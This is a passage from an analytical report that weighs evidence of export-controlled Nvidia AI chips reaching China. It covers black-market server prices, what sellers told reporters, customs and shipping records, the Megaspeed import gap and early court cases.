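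| Date | Server | Million yuan | Million US dollars | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 8 B200s | 3–3.5 | 0.42–0.49 | DIGITIMES |
| About December 2025 | 8 B300s | 4 | 0.56 | TechNews |
| April 2026 | 8 B300s | 5.5–7 | 0.77–0.99 | 财经杂志 |
| June 2026 | 8 B300s | Over 8 | Over 1.1 | 快科技 |
| September 2026 | 8 B300s | Over 15 | Over 2.1 | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | 8 B300s | Over 17 | Over 2.4 | 财经杂志 |
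| 9 November 2026 | 8 B300s | About 20 | 2.8 | Downing |
| 3 December 2026 | 8 B300s | About 21 | 3 | 方 |

Where a report gives only one currency, the other figure is converted at 7.1 yuan to the dollar. The "rack" in Downing's headline is almost certainly one eight-chip server, as it is in DIGITIMES' report. Nvidia also sells racks of 72 linked chips, so a researcher who takes the word literally could overcount the chips by a factor of nine.

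The premium over the American price is more informative than the price itself. In the cases Grunewald and Fist collected, mostly from 2023 and 2024, the median resale price was 1.3 times the list price. The B200 servers of July 2025 cost about 1.5 times the standard price. By October 2026, the B300 server cost more than four times the American factory price of $550,000 reported by 财经杂志, or about six times the $400,000 reported by 快科技. The premium has clearly grown, whichever of the two base prices is used.

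Corriere del Ticino's *«In Cina prezzi record sul mercato nero per i chip di Nvidia»* (2026) treats June's record prices as a sign that the controls had become harder to get around. Comparison with the American market supports this. According to 方, the hourly rent for a B300 in the United States fell 7% between October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19, while rents in China rose nearly 10% from mid-November. Worldwide demand can't explain that difference. Resellers in Shenzhen also said they had no B300s left and offered customers H200s, H100s or A100s instead.

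But Chinese demand probably also rose. The November rule on remote access pushed some customers who had rented chips abroad into the domestic market. That can explain some of the latest increase, but not the doubling or tripling between April and October. Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, attributes the 2024 fall in prices to both larger supply and less panic buying.

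The Chinese government's actions can also raise resale prices. While Chinese customs officials were holding H200s at the border, resellers were asking 50% more than the official Chinese list price for eight-chip servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. A researcher who looked only at the price might have mistakenly attributed the premium to American enforcement.

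Even in a real shortage, chip prices and deliveries can rise together if demand grows faster than smuggling. High prices also increase the reward for smuggling. A server bought for $550,000 and sold for $2.4 million leaves $1.85 million for the people in between, which should attract new suppliers unless the legal risk or the difficulty of buying servers abroad has grown just as fast.

The most recent figures deserve the least weight, because they are asking prices for a product that sellers say they don't have. In October 2026, when Northwestern Polytechnical agreed to pay 437,350 yuan per H200, Shenzhen sellers were asking more than 2.1 million yuan per B300, including its share of the server. That is nearly five times as much for a chip that is roughly two and a half times as fast. Some buyers may need the newer chip badly enough to pay that much, but a few published B300 contracts would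 be much better evidence of the market price than any number of quotes.

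## What sellers say and show to reporters

A reporter who contacts a seller can ask about what an advertisement leaves out, such as where the chips came from, who bought the last batch and whether there is a contract. Several news organisations have done this since 2023, and some of the deals they describe are far larger than any in the university procurement notices. But most of the answers come from people trying to make a sale, so their reliability depends on what the seller could have known and what evidence he could show.

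### How reporters found sellers who would talk

For The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024), reporters searched industry chat groups, supplier directories and shopping sites. They found more than 70 distributors offering restricted Nvidia chips and contacted 25 of them. They also interviewed a Singapore broker known as Brother Jiang and a student who had carried six of his chips to China in a suitcase.

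A month later, Swanson and Fu described the trade in Shenzhen's electronics market in a New York Times article, *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. The article draws on more than 85 interviews with officials, executives and analysts. According to Epoch AI, the newspaper found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips but spoke to only 11.

The Financial Times relied more on documents when it investigated sales of B200s in July 2025. Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025) lists the newspaper's sources as sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge.

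In ChinaTalk's interview *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China*, Steve Burke, who runs the hardware-review channel GamersNexus, describes how he made his August 2025 film. He first emailed Vinci Chow, an academic at the Chinese University of Hong Kong who had appeared in an old Reuters story. Chow would not reveal his suppliers but told Burke where to look. Burke then searched the trading site Alibaba for banned chips by name and messaged the sellers, and two middlemen agreed to take part.

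Two other sets of interviews are narrower. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, covers firms that repair the chips. The Washington Post talked to vendors in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, in November 2026, and *Hatszoros áron árulják az Nvidia chipjeit Kínában* (2026), a Hungarian report from HardverFokusz.hu, relays what two of them said.

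| Investigation | Who spoke | Names given | What they showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, July 2024 | 25 distributors contacted, a broker, a courier | Nickname for the broker | Transaction records, customs filings, photographs |
| Swanson and Fu, August 2024 | 11 shops | Mostly none | Photographs and a supplier's message for one order |
| Financial Times, July 2025 | Several people with direct knowledge | Main selling company named | Sales contracts |
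| BNN Bloomberg, July 2025 | 2 repair firms, other industry sources | None | Test room, seen in the firm's advertising |
| GamersNexus, August 2025 | Middlemen, users, repairers, a US-based buyer | Some names, some nicknames | Chips on camera, one card bought |
| The Washington Post, November 2026 | At least 2 vendors | One full name, one surname | Asking prices |

Sellers who talk to reporters may not be typical. Brother Jiang said he avoided big orders because they were "too conspicuous", and many of the sellers the Journal verified claimed to get dozens of chips a month. A month later The New York Times described a single order of more than 2,000 chips, which would take a seller handling three dozen a month over four and a half years to supply.

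Burke's interviews have a different bias. GamersNexus explains in the film that each person led the team to at least one other, so the film mostly follows connected people. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

### Why a seller talks, and how much he knows

A Shenzhen trader who describes his stock is not admitting to a crime under Chinese law. One of Burke's two middlemen, a solo trader called Vincent, thought American export rules were none of China's business. Both were also curious to see how Western media worked.

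Sellers can also gain publicity by talking to reporters. A seller who tells a newspaper that he can deliver in two weeks is also telling future customers, and a Beijing distributor's assurance to the Journal that "there is always a way" could appear in an advertisement. Sellers' explanations of the market can serve the same purpose. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a seller called GPU Mart said November's rule on remote access had driven a surge of B300 sales. GPU Mart knows how many servers it sold, but it can only partly know why its customers wanted them, and talk of a rush helps anyone selling the chip at several times its American price.

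Some sellers know very little about their goods. Vincent asked Burke whether the RTX 5090 was banned, and was baffled to hear that it was, since anyone could buy one in the market. His statements are good evidence of what he pays and charges, but hardly evidence that a card was exported illegally from another country. A reseller who buys from another reseller may know only about that last sale. Wu, a Huaqiangbei vendor, said that his cards came through Hong Kong. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how they got to Hong Kong.

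Burke asked nearly everyone whether Nvidia knew about the trade and wanted to stop it. Several people answered with the same Chinese idiom, about keeping one eye open and the other closed. Law (2025), in *Gamers Nexus Investigation Reveals Sprawling AI GPU Black Market Operation In China*, takes this to mean that Nvidia is "clearly turning a blind eye", but a trader in Shenzhen has no way of knowing what Nvidia's managers know. The idiom is common and Burke was asking for opinions, so the answers show little beyond what these traders think of Nvidia.

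The same problem affects guesses about the whole market. Grunewald and Fist cite the founder of a Chinese start-up who estimated in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. A founder who buys chips can know what they cost and how long they take to arrive, but not how many are in the country. His figure matches the 100,000 that Grunewald and Fist derived from online listings, but two rough numbers could agree by chance or because people in the trade repeat the same figure.

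### When the reporter looks like a customer

The Journal's article does not explain how its reporters introduced themselves to the 25 distributors, and this affects how to read the answers. A seller who expects a sale has reason to quote a realistic price and explain his terms, because a customer will soon find out if they are wrong. He also has reason to claim stock he doesn't have and to play down the legal risk. If he promises a supposed customer 50 chips in two weeks, that is evidence of an offer, but not that he has ever delivered that many.

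A seller who knows he is talking to a journalist has no sale to close, so he may be more willing to admit that stock is short. But he is likely to be more guarded about his suppliers.

Burke's approach combined the two. He told sellers he was making a video and offered to buy a card if they would talk to him, and many couldn't tell whether he was a customer. The offer gave sellers a reason to talk and to have a real card ready, but no particular reason to be truthful about where it came from.

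Talking to buyers avoids some of these problems, since a buyer has nothing to advertise. The Journal verified purchases with Chinese buyers who had used these sellers, which makes its findings much stronger than quotes from distributors alone. An early Reuters report had a prospective buyer who gave his name. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, quotes Ivan Lau, co-founder of the Hong Kong start-up Pantheon Lab, who wanted two to four A100s. Two vendors had quoted him HK$150,000 (about $19,150) per card, without warranty or support. Lau had not yet bought any, so his account shows that vendors offered the chips, but not that either could deliver them.

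### Ranking the statements

The table ranks sellers' statements from weakest to strongest and matches them to the six questions.

| What the reporter has | Questions it can help to answer | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed seller's claim | Was the chip sought? | Whether the seller is exaggerating, guessing or repeating someone else |
| A named seller's claim | Was the chip sought? | The same, though others can look into the seller |
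| A claim with a contract or photograph | Was it sought, and was a supplier chosen? Sometimes, which version was it? | Delivery; whether the paper is genuine and the pictured goods are the seller's |
| A chip seen and tested on site | Was it delivered, and was it a controlled version? | When and how it arrived, and often who will use it |

The table doesn't show whether the chip left lawfully, because no seller's statement is enough to establish that alone. As with procurement notices, determining it requires knowing the model, the date and the route.

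The order has exceptions. An unnamed person who arranged a deal is a better source than a named trader who heard about it. A guilty plea can be stronger evidence than anything a seller tells a reporter, because the defendant faces punishment for the admission.

A seller's name is also of limited help. Jason Cheng, another of the Huaqiangbei vendors, said that his customers included Russians and Iranians. A researcher could look for his company in the register and for its past contracts. But "Jason" may be a name he uses only with foreigners, and Cheng is a common surname, so the search could easily fail. His claim could also be untrue even though he gave his name, since a trader might boast about having customers worldwide.

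Vendors in the district were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight B300s. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, writes that finding the chips is "simply a matter of asking the right person". Needing to find the right person makes the sales a little less open than the title implies.

### Contracts, customs filings and photographs

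The biggest order in The New York Times' report came from a business owner who said he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photographs and a message in which he and his supplier arranged the April delivery for $103 million. Epoch AI lists what is evidently the same order under the name Leslie Zhou. The message is much stronger evidence than his word alone, because it gives a date and a price that can be compared with other deals. Still, the owner chose what to show, and photographs of some servers can't establish that there were 250 of them.

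The price was about $50,000 per chip. In the same month The Information, a technology news site, reported that a broker who calls himself William had handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, also $50,000 each. A third order in Epoch AI's list, from a seller called Mike, comes to about $48,000 per chip. Sellers who made up their deals separately would be unlikely to arrive at such similar prices.

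These prices are well above the $32,400 that the Journal's sellers typically asked for an H100 that summer. The rest of the server accounts for part of the difference, since the Journal's price for a whole server was more than $300,000, or more than $37,500 per chip. Timing may also have contributed, because the Journal's sellers said prices had more than halved in a year, so a buyer who ordered several months earlier would have paid more.

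Nvidia told The New York Times that it complies with the export controls but "cannot track products after they are sold". The newspaper found no evidence that the banned chips in the markets had come directly from the company. However, Epoch AI quotes The Information's account that William's order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. If so, Nvidia should have a record of the visit, which makes this one of the few claims by an unnamed broker that someone else could confirm.

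The Journal had customs filings showing that in March 2024 a Shenzhen merchant received 20 Nvidia GPUs from Singapore and 40 from an exporter based in Taiwan. The filings did not give the model, but the merchant told the Journal that they were A100s. The filings show that the GPUs were delivered and were not old stock already in China. Only the merchant's word indicates that they were a controlled version, and he had a commercial reason to say A100 even if the boxes held gaming cards. Nvidia replied that it applies the same standard to all transactions, "large or small". Dell and Super Micro said that they comply with the controls and act when they discover illicit behaviour.

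The six chips in the student's suitcase are even harder to identify. The Journal describes them as roughly the size of a Nintendo Switch but doesn't name the model. Epoch AI's tables list them as A100s in one place and H100s in another. Six chips make no difference to a national total, but the example shows how a dataset can end up with a detail that was never in the interview.

The Financial Times had the strongest documentary evidence. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) reports that several Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May 2025 to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI groups. The contracts the Financial Times reviewed showed shipments "estimated to be more than" $1 billion. The total is an estimate of sales, and some of the servers may never have arrived, but those that did were almost certainly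 diverted.

One company accounted for a large part of the total. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, identifies it as Gate of the Era, which started up in Anhui province in February 2025. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* puts sales by the company and its affiliates at nearly $400 million since mid-May, at $489,000 per rack. Swarajya prices such racks at up to 3.95 million yuan, or $552,000. Swarajya's price is almost exactly 13% higher, so the two are probably the same price before and after value-added tax.

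Swarajya describes each "rack" as the size of a large suitcase and about 150 kilograms, which again fits a single eight-chip server. On that basis, $400 million would buy 5,800 to 6,500 B200s, depending on whether the total includes tax. That July, traders told Reuters that a server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan. This supports the price in the contracts but not the volume.

China Century, a Shanghai company linked to Gate of the Era, denied procuring Nvidia chips and said it focused on "smart city work". The denial covers only China Century's own purchases, so it could be true even if Gate of the Era sold every server in the contracts. Super Micro assembled the racks, but the Financial Times found no evidence that the company was involved in smuggling them. Nvidia said it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

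### Chips that reporters saw

Burke bought an RTX 5090 at a middleman's office in Shenzhen and walked out with it, so delivery is not in doubt. As a professional hardware reviewer, he would also be hard to fool about the model. GamersNexus describes the card as smuggled into China. But Burke told ChinaTalk that Chinese factories assemble many RTX 5090s, and in the film he wondered what stops a card from disappearing off the production line. Such a card would have reached the Shenzhen market without crossing a border, though BIS might still consider its sale a breach.

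The purchase is also weak evidence about data-centre chips, because a gaming card is much easier to get and to carry. The film does show A100s, and one professor stressed on camera that his GPUs were "legally obtained". That is quite possible for any A100 he bought before late August 2022, but it is easier to identify a chip by looking at it than to tell when it arrived.

Burke came closest to a large shipment in Taiwan, at a company that tests equipment for other firms. There he saw several Grace Blackwell systems, which combine Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with its Grace CPUs. When he asked where they were going, someone told him China. The systems were certainly powerful enough to need a licence, but the only evidence of their destination is one person's casual remark, and they had not yet left. The company did not allow filming, so viewers have to rely on Burke's memory.

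Running a chip gives a reporter better evidence that it is genuine than looking at it does. The Journal thought counterfeits of Nvidia's best chips would be nearly impossible to make, either physically or in performance. That may be too confident about appearance. TweakTown's *Repair channel buys ASUS RTX 4090 for $222 and finds plastic die* describes a Chinese repairer who bought a gaming card that looked real until he removed the thermal paste, which conducts heat away from the chip, and found a block of plastic with Nvidia markings. The seller had described the card as broken, so the buyer did not expect it to run. The Journal is right about performance, however, because a plastic block can't do calculations and an older chip with a false label would be too slow. A reporter could detect either by running a known program for a few minutes and comparing the speed with Nvidia's published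 figures.

In the film, the team met a man in Arizona who bought graphics cards from Americans and tested them with a battery-powered rig in his Prius. The rig ran FurMark, a program that puts a heavy load on a GPU. According to GamersNexus, he stripped the cards and shipped the GPUs to companies in China. The test is good evidence that he wanted working cards, but it doesn't show that the GPUs reached China.

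### Repair shops

Repair firms are better sources than traders in some respects, because they handle the chips and have to test them, and a worn-out chip has usually been in use. Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that about a dozen companies offered such repairs and that their own work was mostly on H100s. These repairs are evidence that the chips were delivered and used and, for H100s, strong evidence that they were diverted.

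The first firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and took on AI chips in late 2024. Demand was so high that its owners set up a new company, which now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month. Its advertising shows a room for up to 256 servers, where staff test repaired chips under the conditions of a customer's data centre. The second firm had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them and could handle up to 200 a month.

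Together, the two firms can do up to 8,400 repairs a year. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If both firms were working at full capacity, their customers would have roughly 17,000 to 42,000 AI chips in use. The true number could be much lower, because "up to 500" is a maximum and the same chip can come back twice. The estimate also includes A100s, many of which entered China lawfully, but it leaves out the other ten or so firms.

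Repair prices seem to contradict Nvidia's statement to Reuters that using restricted products without its approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per repair, or 4% to 9% of the Journal's 2024 price for an H100. Burke was told that the failed part is often a component worth a few cents, and he pointed out that repairs keep in circulation controlled chips that would otherwise drop out.

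Repairs also make the chips harder to trace. Burke came across a university accelerator that someone seemed to have assembled from parts of several defective ones. Such a card's serial number may belong to only one of its parts. The repairers presumably know who owns the chips they fix, but they named no customers to Reuters.

Nvidia's public position has since shifted. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, the company calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and insists that it remains a non-factor. Nvidia thus concedes that some smuggling happens and disputes only its scale, on which interviews with individual sellers provide the weakest evidence.

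### What anonymity costs the reader

The repair firms would not let Reuters name them because they did not want to attract scrutiny from American or Chinese authorities. Their fear is reasonable, since a trader who breaks no Chinese law can still end up on the Entity List, or face arrest if he travels to a country that cooperates with the United States. Without anonymity, reporters would probably get fewer interviews, and mostly with people who had little to tell.

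Readers can't tell whether two newspapers interviewed the same person. Grunewald and Fist count six news outlets that independently reported large-scale smuggling. The outlets may have worked independently, but the Journal and The New York Times both looked for sellers in Shenzhen within weeks of each other, and some of the Journal's 25 distributors could also be among the Times' 11 shops. If so, the two papers agree on delivery times partly because they spoke to the same sellers.

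Procurement records can name a supplier without giving reporters a way to question it. Baptista could name the supplier of Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200s but found no way to contact it, whereas the Journal could question Brother Jiang at length but gives readers only his nickname.

Film is easier to check because viewers can see the goods and hear the questions. But YouTube removed Burke's documentary within days of its release after a copyright complaint, so anyone who wanted to check a scene needed another copy. GamersNexus published a written version in December 2025.

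Reporters could give readers more to check without naming anyone. They could publish the date, model and quantity from a contract, and say whether the seller knew he was talking to a journalist and whether they saw the goods or only a picture. A serial number would be far more useful, but it could lead investigators from the first buyer along the chain to the seller, so a reporter who has promised anonymity usually has to leave it out.

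## Shipping data, company records and site counts

Procurement notices and seller statements mostly show what happens to chips once they are in China. To find out how the chips got there, investigators look at the countries they passed through. A customs record can show that a server entered Malaysia or left Vietnam, a company register can identify the importer's owner, and a visit to the data centre can show whether the server is still there.

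### What a customs record contains

When goods cross a border, the importer or exporter files a declaration, often through a broker. It normally gives the date, the sender, the recipient (the consignee), a description of the goods, a tariff code, a quantity or weight, and a declared value. Some countries let data companies sell records of individual shipments, while others publish only totals. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data to investigate the Singapore company Megaspeed, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025).

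Tariff codes are too broad to identify a chip. Nvidia's products usually fall under 8473.30, a code for computer parts, and TrendForce notes that codes alone cannot separate AI servers from basic laptops. Totals by code can still show a trend. For example, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia began to rise after the United States restricted AI chip sales to China, but Malaysia was also building its own data centres.

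Shipment descriptions can be more precise, but shippers write them, and Tom's Hardware lists false declarations among the smuggling methods that US authorities have uncovered. A search for "H100" therefore mainly finds shippers who saw no reason to hide the chips. There may be many such shippers, because countries along the route do not necessarily enforce US export rules. Singapore does not, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), but it does prosecute companies that lie about where goods are going.

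The consignee is often a freight company or a trader, which may send the goods on to another place. In the Singapore investigation, several companies bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. In March 2025 the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said it was not yet known "whether Malaysia was a final destination" (Fortune, 2025). Twenty months later the police were still investigating. The ministry said they could not rely on the companies' own declarations and needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up. The police had asked the American authorities several times to help get information from Super Micro. A journalist with purchased data will rarely be able to follow a server across two borders if a police force has this much trouble doing so.

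### Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

In 2024 C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The same company had sent "similar server hardware" to a consignee in Beijing. Manufacturers make thousands of servers of the same model, so a matching model doesn't prove that the exported servers were the imported ones, but matching serial numbers would. Dates and quantities can also help. If a company with no data centre imports 20 servers in March and exports 20 of the same model in April, they are probably the same machines.

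An investigator can show diversion without identifying the individual machine. A server with H100s needed a licence to go from Vietnam to Beijing, wherever the company had got it. Whether the exported server still had its GPUs matters more, since a trader can remove them and sell them separately. The declared value is a useful check because the GPUs account for most of the price. A server declared at $20,000 either lacks them or has a false declared value. Identifying the individual machine becomes important when the investigator wants to know which manufacturer or distributor supplied it.

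C4ADS' second use of trade data was much larger. In September 2026, it reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 per shipment.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes Chinese tax invoices for 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers that Sharetronic, a Chinese firm that sells and rents AI servers, sold to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. That is about $299,000 per server. At that price, the average C4ADS shipment was worth slightly less than one eight-chip server, and all 50 together were worth about 45 servers, or 360 chips. If the shipments were mostly loose A100s at around $12,000 each, the total would be closer to 1,100 chips. The total would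 also be higher if the shippers understated the values, which they might do to save on import duty.

Shipment values may have varied widely around the average. If one shipment was worth $5 million, the other 49 averaged only $171,000. Still, the total is small, which fits the accounts of small traders who told reporters that they avoided big orders. C4ADS calls all 50 shipments diverted, which is convincing for H100s, but A800s that left before 23 October 2023 would not have needed a licence unless the buyer was on the Entity List.

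The Sharetronic invoices cover about 2,460 chips if each server held eight, far more than the 50 shipments. They are also better evidence than an award notice because they record a sale and give the server model. Bloomberg, which found the invoices, could not tell which chips were in the servers, but every chip option for those servers was under US export controls at the time. The invoices don't show how Sharetronic got the servers. The buyer was a Sharetronic subsidiary, so the price may not be a market price, although it is close to the $300,000 that Semafor reported.

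### Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its customers include the Chinese technology company Alibaba. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. That left 50,000 unaccounted for, worth about $1.7 billion at the average import price.

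This method compares chip imports with the number counted on site. It works without tracking individual chips, but both figures have to be right. The import figure combines two countries' records, so a server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could be counted twice. Nvidia also seems to have counted servers and converted the total into GPUs, which would include GPUs that had been removed from their servers. Tom's Hardware mentions smugglers who removed the chips after an inspection.

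The published figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. More than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, so fewer than 68,000 were older models. Even if Nvidia found all of those, at least 18,000 of the 86,000 must have been Blackwells, yet Cryptopolitan reports that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand in the data centres. Perhaps the 86,000 included machines in storage, the two figures came from different visits, or many older chips were missing from the customs data.

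A later account describes the gap differently. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found Nvidia had given US officials a count of its hardware partners' chip sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. If so, Nvidia may have found every chip it knew about. In mid-November 2025, it said the chips its partners had sent to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be", which could be true of 86,000 chips without applying to the rest.

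Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a newer Blackwell product, that November. They were worth about $787 million, or $44,900 each, and would fill about 244 racks of 72 chips. The Commerce Department has allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacements since the ban, but this is far too much hardware to be spares. Unless the records are wrong, somebody in Nvidia's supply chain was still delivering to Megaspeed after the ban.

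| Possible explanation | What supports it | What counts against it or is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were in storage | Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to start; Nvidia says it found missing hardware in warehouses | Nvidia has not said how many chips it found there |
| They arrived after the count | The GB300s came in November 2025 | Explains about a third of the gap at most |
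| The customs records count some chips twice | The total combines two countries | Nobody has published evidence of this |
| Megaspeed resold them lawfully outside China | Such a sale was possible without a licence | No known buyer |
| Someone sent them to China | An indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped to ship servers there | No public record traces the 50,000 chips to China |

Storage is the best innocent explanation. A company that expected to need licences from mid-May had good reason to buy early, even if its data centres weren't ready. Tom's Hardware relays a report that US inspectors had already found Nvidia servers in sealed crates at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024. The article treats the crates as a possible sign of re-export, but one would also expect to see them at a site still under construction.

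Storing chips is expensive, however. At the 10 yuan per chip-hour that the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed to pay for H800s, the owner of 50,000 idle chips would lose about $50 million in rent every month. A delay of a few months is believable, but a year would be much harder to explain. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 50,000 such chips would need more than 60 megawatts before cooling. An investigator could also compare that figure with a site's power supply without going inside.

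Nvidia could probably settle much of this by publishing what it found in the warehouses, but its statements have become less definite. In mid-December 2025, a month after saying the chips were where they should be, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. They might have known the equipment under a subsidiary's name, or the equipment might have moved. Nvidia declined to comment, and may now have legal reasons to say little because of a criminal investigation.

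Megaspeed denies breaking any export rules. In November 2026 it said that the allegations lacked "verifiable evidence" and that it had hired outside lawyers to look into them, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026).

### Who owns Megaspeed

Even a count that found every chip still in Malaysia might not clear Megaspeed, because BIS requires a licence for controlled chips that go to a Chinese-headquartered firm anywhere in the world. If Megaspeed is really such a firm, its imports could have been illegal.

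Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises the ownership chain that Bloomberg found. Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. About five months after the first chip controls, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 that company sold it to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who later became chief executive. Four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner.

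The requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms took effect that month. The sale may have been an attempt to make the company look lessChinese, or a genuine change of ownership by a business that wanted to comply. Nvidia says that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and operates entirely outside China. C4ADS says only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

A shareholder register doesn't establish who runs a company. On paper, Huang's company sold Megaspeed in 2023, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says she was its chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" when police investigated her in 2025. The ministry also says that she knowingly gave police inaccurate information to downplay her role, but that police found too little evidence to establish that she had committed an offence over the declarations. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

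Other clues point towards China. Bloomberg found a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding and advertised jobs near Shanghai involving restricted Nvidia GPUs. US senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote in a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate that most of Megaspeed's executives were based in China and that Tan lived in Shanghai. The letter repeats press reports, so it adds no independent evidence, but where executives work is relevant to where a company is headquartered.

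Finding out who funded Megaspeed's imports could reveal more, because whoever lent or paid the billions of dollars probably knows where the chips are. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, and its imports up to November 2025 cost about 800 times that. The gap alone isn't suspicious, since cloud companies often borrow against their hardware or take payment in advance from customers.

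### The inquiries

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 its agents carried out an on-site check with the Singapore authorities. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement doesn't give the result of the check or say how many chips the agents saw.

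On 23 November 2026 BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS based the rule on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say in it that any took place. The rule is therefore not evidence about the 50,000 chips, though BIS may know more than it has published. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

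The listing may help researchers search company records because it gives "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies. It also places a firm called PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, but PT is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, so searching both countries' registers would be sensible.

*Chinese electronics CEO indicted over claims he worked with Megaspeed* (Haslam, 2026) reports that in December US prosecutors accused Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who owns and runs a Chinese electronics company, of working with Megaspeed to finance AI servers and help ship them to China. The indictment is the first to allege directly that Megaspeed was involved in evading the controls. Even if prosecutors prove it, the case would account only for the servers it covers, which may be a small part of the gap.

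Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed and six people is still open. Malaysia is checking whether the chips that Megaspeed's local unit imported went on to another country. The Malaysian trade ministry had said in late 2025 that there was no clear evidence of violations.

### Chips in Indonesia, customer in China

In 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to an Indonesian company that was to use them to serve a Chinese customer. The chips stayed in Indonesia. An Indonesian company with no Chinese parent could import them without a licence at the time, and Epoch AI notes that the rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use such chips remotely, subject to limits on who they were and what they did. In trade data, this deal would look much like Megaspeed's imports, with powerful chips arriving in Southeast Asia for the benefit of a Chinese firm.

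The same may be true of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. If Megaspeed isn't headquartered in China, renting the chips to Alibaba from Malaysia could have been as lawful as the Indonesian deal. The fact that the customer is Chinese is therefore weak evidence of diversion in both cases.

A deal like the Indonesian one would probably need a licence today. Indonesia is one of the five countries covered by the rule of 19 November 2026, and the chips would also exceed the rule's limit on remote access. Each chip exceeds the H200 policy's ceiling of 21,000 TPP, so 2,300 of them would provide more than 48 million TPP, four times the remote-access limit.

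## What court cases add and how they test public tracing

American investigators can open shipments and see who paid for them, which a journalist with customs data can't do. Court papers in recent smuggling cases contain some of what the investigators found. Prosecutors have proved little of it in court so far, but it is detailed enough to test the public notices, advertisements and interviews.

### What investigators can obtain

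Investigators can get private messages by seizing phones and obtaining court orders. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes several from a case against three men. In March 2024 Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly told Matthew Kelly to delete every reference to China from a business pitch. When Kelly replied that others had already seen the details, Zheng assured him that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

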